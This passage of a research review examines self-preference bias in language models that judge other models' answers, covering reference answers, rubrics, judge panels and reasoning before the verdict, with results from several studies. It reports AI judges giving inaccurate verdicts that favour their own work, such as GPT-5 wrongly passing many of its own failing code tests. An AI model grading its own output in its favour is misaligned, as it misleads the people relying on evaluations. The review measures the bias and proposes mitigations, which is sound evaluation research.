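Suppose that a correct reference cuts the two rates to 5% and 8%. The judge then passes 8% of its own wrong answers and 6.5% of the others', so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 1.5. A reference can therefore reduce measured self-preference by correcting the judge's ignorance and repeated mistakes, even if it doesn't reduce favouritism.

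Applying the proxy baseline of Roytburg and colleagues with and without a reference could separate these effects. If the excess self-preference also fell with the reference, the reference would be reducing favouritism as well as ignorance. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants a fair ranking, because an undeserved win distorts the ranking whatever its cause.

### References the judge writes itself

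When a judge uses its own answer as the reference, its verdicts depend more on whether it can solve the problem. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges on 21 tasks. Each judge first answered every question, then marked answers by three other models, with or without its own answer as the reference. Judges never marked their own answers, so the study measures accuracy, not self-preference.

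For each question, let G be 1 if the judge solved it and 0 if it didn't. Let J be 1 if its verdict was right, and A be 1 if the answer it was marking was correct. The team needed to control for A because most judges tended to mark answers correct, which made them look more accurate when the answers were good. They therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely G and J move together after removing the linear effect of A:

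r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A)·r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)]

On MMLU Pro, a harder version of the factual test MMLU, the average partial correlation was 0.23 without a reference and 0.53 with self-written references. Over the three datasets that the paper reports in most detail, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average.

Lin and colleagues present the stronger link as an advantage, since it lets people choose a judge by how well it answers questions. But it doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. On MMLU Pro, self-written references beat prompted reasoning only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. The team expects that threshold to vary between datasets.

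When a judge's self-written reference is wrong, the resulting grading errors favour its own answers. With "29" as its reference, Birch rejects Alder's correct "28" and correctly rejects Cedar's "30". The only wrong answer it accepts is "29". Across many questions, such a judge fails its rivals' correct answers while passing its own mistakes and those of any model that shares them.

This helps explain why Krumdick and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers more when they used references they had written themselves than when they had no reference. Their description also suggests that a judge's reference was the same answer it had given in the benchmark. If so, a judge grading itself was comparing its answer with an identical copy, and even an unbiased judge that only checked for a match would have marked it correct.

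Krumdick and colleagues warn that references written by a judge could still increase its bias even after people have verified them. Verification should remove the repeated mistakes, but the judge may still give extra credit to answers that resemble the reference in style or method, as its own answers are likely to. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using references from a model that is neither the judge nor one of those being compared.

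### When the reference contradicts the judge

A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o did not follow some of the deliberately wrong references, although the prompt described them as correct. One reference had the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account swapped. GPT-4o pointed out the error and marked another model's accurate answer as correct.

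In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this behaviour with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each reference with a wrong answer, either a random one of the same type or a plausible one. For example, in a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, or with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. Each judge then marked one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A verdict counted as accurate if it followed the reference in the prompt, even when that reference was false.

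The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, before and after the swap.

| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

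A judge that rejected every answer after the swap would score 50%, because half the answers don't match the new reference. A judge that ignored the reference and relied on its own correct knowledge would score 0%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2%, which suggests that it often accepted the original answer as well as rejecting the one that matched the new reference.

The problem seems to be caused by conflict between the reference and the judge's existing knowledge. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and it fell less on questions about fast-changing facts. Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference, but GPT-5 almost always followed it. With GPT-4o, stronger instructions to use the reference reduced the drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points for random replacements, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 for plausible ones.

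In most of these tests the judge was right and the reference was false, so overruling the reference would often be sensible outside the experiment. Harmful self-preference involves the opposite situation, in which the reference is right and the judge is wrong. These results don't mean that judges will always ignore the reference in that situation.

Another test by Lee and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They took questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original reference and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. Accuracy was nearly the same with both references. They take this as evidence that judges follow a reference that agrees with them. But the original references contradicted the judges' answers, so the result also suggests that judges followed references they disagreed with about equally well.

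That fits the large improvement Krumdick and colleagues found on questions the judge had failed. This may be because many wrong answers are guesses, and a judge that guessed has little basis for overruling a plausible reference. A judge that has learned something false is more likely to overrule a correct reference, and the judges' strong support for their own wrong MMLU answers suggests that some of what they learned is false. Lee and colleagues didn't have judges mark their own answers, so their study can't show how often a judge that has learned something false would overrule a correct reference to pass its own mistake.

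### References for open-ended writing

The February question has one correct answer, but a bedtime story about leap years can be good in many ways. If the reference is a story about a frog born on February 29, it can help a judge notice that another story gets the rule for century years wrong, but it can't help the judge decide whether a funny story about a calendar maker is better than a gentle one about the frog. A judge that treats the reference as the standard may reward the story that resembles it more.

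When a judge matches answers to a reference, whoever wrote the reference has a large influence on the result. If Birch wrote the reference story about the frog, Birch's other stories will probably resemble it, and any judge that uses it this way will favour them. This would look like self-preference if Birch were the judge, but replacing Birch with another judge wouldn't remove the bias.

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) provide evidence that references change verdicts on open-ended tasks. To train smaller judges, they collected GPT-4's judgments of answer pairs for about 100,000 tasks, with and without a reference. GPT-4 gave most pairs different scores when it had a reference. Zhu and colleagues consider this useful because changing the reference can change a judge's preferences without retraining it.

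The study's trained judges did poorly when a reference answer was added or removed after training. Removing the reference from a random share of the training examples reduced the problem. The study measures the judges' agreement with other verdicts, mainly GPT-4's, so it doesn't show whether references reduce self-preference.

Image captions offer a more direct test. A caption can be wrong about the picture, but its writer also chooses which details to mention and how to describe them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) measures self-preference in judges that process both images and text. The judges favoured their own captions with and without references, although adding references significantly changed the size of the bias in most cases.

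In open-ended work, a reference is therefore most useful for checking the parts that have a right answer, such as the facts in a story or the figures in a report. Several references in different styles might stop a judge from treating one style as the standard. A rubric is another option, since it can require the correct leap-year rule without requiring the answer to include a frog.

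## Rubrics that split the verdict into criteria

A rubric for the leap-year story can require the right rule for century years and leave the choice of hero to the writer. Researchers had several reasons to expect less self-preference from a judge that answers yes or no to each requirement. The judge reads one answer at a time, which makes its own writing harder to recognise, and it gives no overall mark that a pleasing style could raise. Personal taste also seems irrelevant to a criterion such as "gives 28 days".

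*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, judges each criterion in a separate call so that one verdict can't influence the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which yes-or-no checklists raised agreement. But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean fairer verdicts, and a checklist doesn't correct a judge's false beliefs.

### Twelve judges and three sets of criteria

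Pombal and colleagues ran the first systematic test. Twelve models answered every prompt, and each then marked all 12 models' answers against the criteria. The team established the correct verdicts differently on each of the three benchmarks. On IFEval, a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as "no commas". On LiveCodeBench, automated tests check the models' programs for 177 problems. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, people wrote the criteria but nobody marked these answers, so the team used a vote among five models.

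The table gives the over-crediting ratio, with 95% intervals, for the largest judge from each developer. The ratio is how often a judge passes its own answers on criteria they fail, divided by how often it does so for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to both.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
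| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |

On IFEval, six of the seven other judges had ratios between 1.03 and 1.15, and GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 1.30. On LiveCodeBench, the seven ratios ranged from 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B to 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B. On HealthBench, they ranged from 0.80 to 1.16.

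Self-preference persists even when a program could check every criterion. Qwen 3 235B wrongly passed its own answers on 80% of the IFEval criteria they failed, compared with 62% for answers from unrelated models. The ratio between these two rates was higher for GPT-5, but this is much weaker evidence because GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers only seven times, about two more than its rate for other models would predict.

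The many ratios near 1 on IFEval are not good evidence of fairness either, because most of the judges missed most failures, whoever had written the answer. Counting commas or words is easy for a program but hard for a language model that only reads the text. The models met 89.7% of the criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would be right that often. Only two judges, GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, were more accurate, at 91% each.

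The ratio also doesn't count the opposite error, where a judge fails an answer on a criterion it meets. About three-quarters of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistakes on IFEval were of this kind. A judge that made this mistake less often with its own answers would be favouring itself, but its ratio wouldn't change.

### Unit tests without a computer

Each LiveCodeBench criterion is a unit test, which pairs an input with the output the program should produce. Suppose Birch writes a program that returns "leap year" for every year divisible by 4. One test has the input 2100 and the expected output "not a leap year". A computer would run the program and find the mismatch at once. A judge that can only read the program has to work out that 2100 is divisible by 4, conclude that the program returns "leap year", and compare that with the expected output. In a longer program, it may have to follow a loop through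 hundreds of steps.

A judge can save effort by deciding whether the program's method looks right and, if it does, passing every test. This would favour the judge's own programs, because the judge is likely to find the method it chose convincing. The study doesn't show how the judges reached their verdicts, but GPT-5's errors fit this explanation. It wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, but only 252 of the 17,722 that the ten unrelated models' programs failed.

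### How an accurate judge gets a ratio of 20

GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 128 times on LiveCodeBench. These errors hardly affect its 97% accuracy, because it gave almost 70,000 verdicts, but they greatly affect the ratio, which divides its 38.0% error rate on its own failures by its average error rate of 1.9% on other models' failures. If its error rate on other models' failures had been twice as high, the ratio would have halved to about 10, with no change in how it judged its own code.

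The bell-curve model from the pairwise comparison shows why accuracy inflates the ratio. Suppose a judge passes a test when its impression of the program is above zero, and its impressions have a standard deviation of 1. For failures that are hard to spot, the average impression is −0.5, and the judge passes 31% of them. A bonus of 0.3 for its own work raises that to 42%, a ratio of 1.4. For obvious failures, with an average of −3, the same bonus raises the rate from 0.13% to 0.35%, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio is larger for the obvious failures, even though the bonus adds only about 0.2 percentage points to their pass rate, compared with 11 points for the failures that are hard to spot.

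This model can also convert the real rates into a bonus. GPT-5's rates of 38.0% and 1.9% imply a bonus of about 1.8, and Llama 4 Maverick's rates of 77.8% and 57.9% imply about 0.6. GPT-5's bonus is about three times Llama 4 Maverick's, a much smaller gap than between their ratios of 20.15 and 1.34. Both bonuses include any difference in how hard the failures were to spot.

The effect on a leaderboard also depends on how many tests the judge's own programs fail. The next table shows that number multiplied by the gap between the two error rates, then divided by the roughly 5,800 tests per model.

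| Judge | Ratio | Own failed tests | Extra passes for itself | Rise in its own score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 337 | 122 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 578 | 96 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 853 | 111 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 2,095 | 416 | 7.2 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would raise their own scores by almost the same amount. Maverick, which has the lowest ratio of the four, would raise its own score the most.

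The intervals for LiveCodeBench are probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual criteria, which treats every test as separate evidence. But each problem has about 33 tests, so GPT-5's 337 failures could come from little more than ten faulty programs, and a judge that misreads one program may get many of its tests wrong. Resampling whole programs would show how much the ratio depends on a few of them. The team's checks for difficulty, which left GPT-5's ratio well above 1, used the same method.

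### Medical criteria without a right answer

For HealthBench, the reference verdict was the majority vote of five models, the judges in the table above with GPT-oss-120B in place of GPT-5. A weakness of this reference is that if one model favours itself and the other four split evenly, its vote decides the reference and its mistake counts as correct.

To measure this effect, Pombal and colleagues recalculated the reference vote for each judge without models from its own family. GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while no other judge's ratio changed by more than 0.02. GPT-oss-120B had appeared fair because the original reference included its family's vote.

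Removing one family of judges doesn't help if the remaining judges share a preference that doctors lack. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested five judges on HealthBench answers that physicians had marked. Four of the five, including Claude Opus 5.5, were newer than the judges in the study by Pombal and colleagues. The judges' majority vote never reached a macro F1 above 0.69 under any of six ways of presenting the criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gives about 0.5. The problem seems worst for matters of taste. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges' agreement with people was 88% of the agreement between people on the quality of a task, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective rubrics.

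Human verdicts are a better reference for measuring self-preference. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write criteria and mark reports by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. When other experts marked a sample again, the verdicts agreed closely (kappa = 0.91). At its medium reasoning setting, o3 marked criteria as met more often than the experts did, by 3.0 percentage points for its own reports, 1.5 for Grok 4's and 0.8 for R1's. Grok 4 was more lenient with R1's reports than with its own. These differences are small, and with about 1,200 verdicts per model, a point or two could be due to chance.

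### Who gains on HealthBench

Pombal and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B, as a judge, raised its own score by 10.9 points and lowered GPT-5's by 12.5. If we add all of this judge's shifts to the reference scores from the five-model vote, Gemma 3 4B rises from tenth place to fifth, almost level with GPT-5, which leads the reference ranking by 8 points.

GPT-5 rated itself 4.6 points above the reference, a five-model vote, which wouldn't have changed its rank here. Part of that bonus may be deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated GPT-5 above the reference, by 1.9 points, so the vote may underrate it.

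Several judges over-credited their own answers less than they over-credited other models' answers. Llama 4 Maverick passed 17% of the criteria its own answers had failed and 24% of those that unrelated models' answers had failed. For the smaller Llama 4 Scout, the rates were 25% and 31%. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.90, but it rose to 1.13 when the comparison included only models of similar quality, so the lower ratio may reflect which models it was compared with. The two Llama ratios stayed below 1 under the same control.

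A ratio below 1 doesn't guarantee a lower score. Scout had a ratio of 0.80 but still raised its own score by 2.6 points. Its answers failed 25,364 criteria, far more than most models' did, so even with a lower error rate it wrongly passed 6,330 of them, compared with an average of 5,533 for each unrelated model. Wrongly failed criteria and criterion weights also affect the score but not the ratio.

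### Wording and topic

Pombal and colleagues used a regression to find which kinds of criteria increase self-preference. It covers about 212,000 verdicts on 400 HealthBench conversations, all on criteria where over-crediting was possible. The regression adjusts for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty, and estimates whether a feature of the criterion raises over-crediting more when the judge marks its own answer.

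The results are odds ratios. An error rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 2 to 9, which is an error rate of 18%. The last column of the table applies each result to a judge that would otherwise over-credit itself 10% of the time.

| Feature of the criterion | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Rate for own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative wording | 1.08 (1.01–1.16) | 10.7% |
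| Complex responses | 1.51 (1.12–2.04) | 14.4% |
| Global health | 2.14 (1.11–4.12) | 19.2% |
| Emergency referrals | 2.15 (1.18–3.92) | 19.3% |
| Communication | 6.53 (1.13–37.7) | 42.1% |

For a negative criterion, such as "says that 2100 is a leap year", a judge over-credits an answer by overlooking the fault. Negative wording has a real but tiny effect. Topic seems to matter more, but the estimates are rough. The interval for communication is so wide that the effect could be slight or enormous, and Pombal and colleagues warn that their method makes intervals somewhat too narrow.

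HealthBench labels criteria by theme and, separately, by the quality they assess. The communication result applies to criteria under the communication theme. Criteria that assess the quality of communication showed no effect (odds ratio 0.97), so the result doesn't mean that judges favour themselves whenever a criterion concerns clarity or tone.

The evidence on criterion length is inconsistent. The paper's abstract lists very short and very long criteria among the most vulnerable to self-preference, but the regression shows no effect of length. The regression tests only for a steady rise or fall with length, so it could miss higher self-preference at both extremes.

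All of these results depend on the five-model vote. Where that vote differs most from a doctor's verdict, a judge that disagrees with the vote may be right, but the regression would still count the disagreement as over-crediting.

### One criterion at a time or all at once

A judge can mark each criterion in a separate call or mark them all in one. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with separate calls. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for the judge to explain away a failure in its own answer.

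The lower ratio may also have another explanation. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that judges lean heavily towards "yes" when they answer a whole list at once, which would lower the ratio without making the judge fairer. For example, if a judge passes 33% of its own failures and 30% of others' in separate calls, its ratio is 1.10. If a single call raises both rates by 30 points, the ratio falls to 1.05, but the gap is still 3 points.

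Separate calls usually matched human verdicts better in that study. On instruction-following tasks, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human experts was 0.46 with separate calls and 0.17 with a single call, and Llama 3.1 70B's figures were almost the same. On essays, Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of 13 criteria, while GPT-4o did better with separate calls on six and with a single call on four. Huynh and colleagues measured accuracy rather than self-preference, but together the two studies support using separate calls, because a small rise in a ratio is a lesser problem than a judge that approves nearly everything.

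An evaluator may still have to score all the criteria in a single call because of cost. The order of the criteria then affects the scores, according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, and averaging over a few random orders reduces the error.

### Dropping disputed criteria

A judge's slight preference for its own answers can change a verdict only in close cases, which are also where judges tend to disagree. Disagreement between judges should therefore help identify the criteria most open to favouritism, without human labels. Pombal and colleagues found that removing criteria with low agreement between judges could reduce self-preference on IFEval.

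*CalibratedRubric* (2026) applied a similar filter and checked the result against human verdicts. On one set of tasks, a stricter threshold raised the kappa between judges and people from 0.66 to 0.74 but left fewer criteria. Judges were still somewhat biased towards "yes", marking 56% to 63% of criteria as met, compared with 47% for people.

The filter still keeps any criterion that all the judges misread in the same way. It may also discard a question that is disputed because it is important, such as whether a reply sends a patient to hospital urgently enough.

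Rewriting disputed criteria instead of dropping them doesn't solve this. Han and Kim had a model clarify the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. Disagreement among judges is a reasonable way to find criteria to inspect, but higher agreement after a rewrite doesn't show that the rewrite worked.

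### A panel of five

Instead of changing the criteria, an evaluator can change who marks them. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of the five judges in the first table. They then calculated how much the panel over-credited each member's answers:

| Panel member | IFEval: alone → panel | LiveCodeBench: alone → panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 → 1.10 | 20.15 → 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 1.78 → 1.29 |
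| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 → 1.19 | 0.83 → 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.34 → 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 → 1.08 | 1.03 → 0.41 |

On LiveCodeBench the ratio fell significantly for every member except Qwen. On IFEval none of the changes was significant.

The panel's ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 probably doesn't reflect much remaining self-preference. GPT-5 has only one vote in five, so it can't get a failed test marked as passed unless at least two other judges make the same mistake. The panel's ratios on LiveCodeBench also roughly follow the strength of the models, from GPT-5 down to Maverick and Gemma, which suggests they mostly measure how hard each model's failures are to spot. If so, GPT-5 is about five times as lenient with its own code as difficulty alone would explain (20.15 divided by 4.18). This is close to the 5.45 that Pombal and colleagues found on tests that both GPT-5 and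 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed.

A panel can also remove most of the harm from self-preference while leaving the ratio above 1. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 40% of its own failures and 5% of other models', a ratio of 8. If it joins four judges that each independently pass 5% of all failures, a majority vote passes 0.6% of the first judge's failures and 0.12% of other models'. The ratio is still about 5, but the gap falls from 35 percentage points to about half a point.

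### Why more judges add little

That example assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. If the four other judges always made their mistakes on the same criteria, they would act as one judge with four votes. The panel would then wrongly pass 5% of failures whether or not the fifth judge favoured its own answers, because voting would no longer correct the errors the other four shared.

Real judges fall between these extremes. Pombal and colleagues looked at the criteria that all 12 models had failed, where the only correct verdict is "not met". Any agreement above chance on these criteria must come from shared mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the five judges scored 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on IFEval. The IFEval figure covers only five criteria.

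Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap costs. Nine judges from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, on items that 100 people had labelled. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

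Choosing judges from different developers doesn't remove the problem, as that panel shows. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that model family, prompt style and training seed didn't explain their shared errors. A panel therefore protects well against favouritism that only one member has, but much less against mistakes or tastes that most members share.

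Pombal and colleagues also compared 2,497 possible panels to find out what makes a good one. They predicted the average of the members' individual ratios rather than the ratio of their joint verdict, so the analysis shows which judges have high ratios but not how well they vote together.

### Rules for writing criteria

1. Let a program check whatever it can. Running the tests would have caught all 128 failures that GPT-5 excused in its own code. This has limits in open-ended work. Han and Kim's editing model looked for criteria that four simple automatic checks could replace, and found none among 75.

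2. Put one requirement in each criterion, and say whether every instance must meet it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that asked for similar software tests to be combined. GPT-5.4 saw that some were, overlooked the repetitive ones that remained, and marked the criterion as met.

3. State explicitly any requirement that goes against normal practice, and check how the judge handles it. In the same study, a criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because it matched the language of the user's prompt.

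4. Describe what a good answer does, not the fault it should avoid. Negative wording increased self-preference on HealthBench, but so little that this rule matters less than the others.

5. Include context and examples of strong and weak answers, then test whether they help the chosen judge. In the essay study by Huynh and colleagues, they raised GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of word choice from 0.45 to 0.55. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same change lowered it from 0.55 to 0.51.

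6. Don't let a model write the criteria for a contest it is in. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers for DeepResearch-Bench, a benchmark of research reports, and then scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on all four of its scales. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias in its favour.

7. Have people mark a sample of the criteria on emergencies and communication, and of those that judges dispute. The HealthBench regression found the largest increases in self-preference on topics like these, and Han and Kim's result shows that agreement among judges can't replace the human check.

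## Reasoning before the verdict

A judge can also write an analysis of the answers before it decides. Unlike a rubric or a reference answer, this adds no new information to the prompt. Researchers have tested it in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the instructions, asking an ordinary model to write a short analysis before it names a winner. A more drastic change is to replace the judge with a reasoning model, which is trained to produce long traces of intermediate work. Some models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason under the same prompt. Replacing the judge complicates any measurement of self-preference, because the new judge's own answers contain different mistakes from the old judge's.

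### How a second attempt can help or harm

Suppose Birch has answered that February 2100 will have 29 days and must compare that with Alder's correct answer, "28". If Birch reasons before judging, it may solve the problem again. If "29" was a slip, the second attempt will probably expose it. But if Birch has wrongly learned that every fourth year is a leap year, it will produce "29" again and choose its own answer, now supported by a written argument. In that case, reasoning has the same weakness as a reference answer Birch wrote itself, since both repeat its mistake.

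An invented example shows how reasoning before the verdict can reduce wrong verdicts while increasing measured self-preference. A judge has answered 100 questions wrongly, 70 through slips and 30 through false beliefs. Without reasoning, it picks at random between right and wrong answers. With reasoning, it rejects 90% of wrong answers to the 70 questions it missed through slips, whoever wrote them. On the other 30, it picks its own wrong answer 90% of the time. It picks another model's different wrong answer half the time, because neither answer matches its own result.

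| | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Own wrong answers chosen | 50 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Other models' wrong answers chosen | 50 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Excess self-preference | 0 points | 12 points |

The judge now makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but its excess self-preference has risen from 0 to 12 points. The judge picks whichever result it rates as correct, so authorship plays no part in this increase.

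A judge can recompute less when the work is open-ended. By reasoning first, it may find a factual error in a bedtime story about leap years, but it can't calculate which of two accurate stories is better. Its reasoning may only justify a preference it already had.

### Falling rates on checkable tasks

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested five ordinary judges with and without a short chain of thought. They also tested five reasoning models of matching size and family, which DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table compares harmful propensity without reasoning, with short reasoning, and in the reasoning models. Harmful propensity is the share of comparisons a judge should lose but awards to itself.

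| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% → 22.8% → 15.3% | 48.1% → 41.2% → 40.2% | 65.4% → 21.1% → 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% → 21.2% → 17.6% | 73.4% → 68.5% → 61.9% | 44.1% → 34.8% → 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 19.3% → 17.0% | 63.6% → 40.4% → 33.1% | 47.7% → 32.7% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% → 27.0% → 24.0% | 68.4% → 63.3% → 53.1% | 53.6% → 41.5% → 12.9% |
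| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% → 56.2% → 34.6% | 76.0% → 57.1% → 55.9% | 50.2% → 30.1% → 5.4% |
| Average | 50.2% → 29.3% → 21.7% | 65.9% → 54.1% → 48.8% | 52.2% → 32.0% → 11.1% |

The rate fell at both steps for every judge on every task. The improvement was smallest on MMLU, which fits the idea that a judge can recheck a calculation more easily than a remembered fact. Chen's team also suggests that reasoning before the verdict helps more on tasks that require more reasoning.

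The benefit of a short chain of thought on MMLU depended heavily on the rival model. When GPT-4o had the right answer, the average self-preference rate fell from 21.8% to 9.6%. When the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B had the right answer, the rate fell only from 95.3% to 93.7%. This may be because the small model explained its correct answers poorly and the judges could not verify them with a few sentences of analysis.

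The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the results well. Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of only 97 tokens before its MATH500 verdicts, yet its rate fell by 38 points. Qwen2.5-32B wrote 126 tokens, and its rate fell by 15 points. A competition problem is hard to solve again in 97 tokens, so the 7B judge may have compared the two solutions instead.

A lower harmful propensity also doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. These judges could declare a tie, which lowers the propensity just as much as choosing the rival's correct answer. The study reports judging accuracy only for judges that didn't reason, so it doesn't show how often judges that stopped wrongly choosing their own answer gave a correct verdict instead.

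### Different judges, different mistakes

The reasoning models appear to have graded their own answers rather than the ordinary models' answers. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues gave them separate prompts for answering the questions and removed the long reasoning traces from their answers before judging.

The published percentages support this. Against Mistral 7B on MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B's rates are 43.5% without reasoning and 39.1% with a short chain, consistent with 10 and 9 choices out of 23. The corresponding reasoning model's rate is 16.7%, which no whole number out of 23 can produce, so its set of losing comparisons was different.

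The difference is especially noticeable for code. Against GPT-4o on MBPP+, Qwen2.5-32B's two rates, 28.0% and 8.0%, are consistent with 25 losing comparisons. Its reasoning counterpart's rate of 1.6% requires at least 61 losing comparisons. The reasoning model therefore seems to have failed more often on these short programs, and its failures may have been easier to spot. Some may also have been technical faults that a reader would miss, so the judge could have called many ties. Easily spotted failures or frequent ties would lower the rate without making the judge fairer.

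The reasoning models also sampled their outputs at a temperature of 0.6, while the ordinary judges always produced their most likely output. Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of choosing its own answer in each order of presentation. If the two draws are independent, it picks its own answer both times in 64% of cases and gives split verdicts, which count as ties, in 32%. Sampling can therefore lower the rate even if the judge's underlying preference stays the same.

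The short-chain results avoid these problems because the same model judged the same answers without random sampling. They are better evidence about reasoning itself than the larger reductions in the reasoning models.

### The retest with a baseline

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-chain test with the same five ordinary judges and added their proxy baseline. The table shows each judge's excess self-preference in percentage points, without and with reasoning.

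| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

With reasoning, all three Qwen judges have a statistically significant excess on MATH500. Llama 3.3 70B and the two larger Qwen judges have one on MMLU, and Llama 3.3 70B also has one on MBPP+. Roytburg's team concludes that reasoning sometimes helps, but not reliably. The team also describes a rise in self-preference on MMLU. The raw rate rose there for four of the five judges, but the excess fell for all five.

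Subtracting the excess from the raw rate gives the probability that a judge assigned to other models' wrong answers. These are the averages for the five judges:

| Task | Own wrong answers | Other models' wrong answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 37.8% → 36.9% | 35.7% → 28.4% | 2.1 → 8.5 |
| MMLU | 56.3% → 60.2% | 43.5% → 57.6% | 12.8 → 2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 30.9% → 28.7% | 26.1% → 26.6% | 4.8 → 2.1 |

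In mathematics, reasoning helped the judges reject other models' mistakes but hardly helped them reject their own. This would happen if they repeated their original error when solving the problem again. The pattern was clearest in Qwen2.5-14B, whose support for other models' wrong answers fell from 38.5% to 27.5% while its support for its own rose from 35.7% to 45.9%.

The MMLU result was the opposite. The judges showed less self-preference, but mainly because they gave much more support to other models' wrong answers. This is hardly an improvement if they accept more errors overall.

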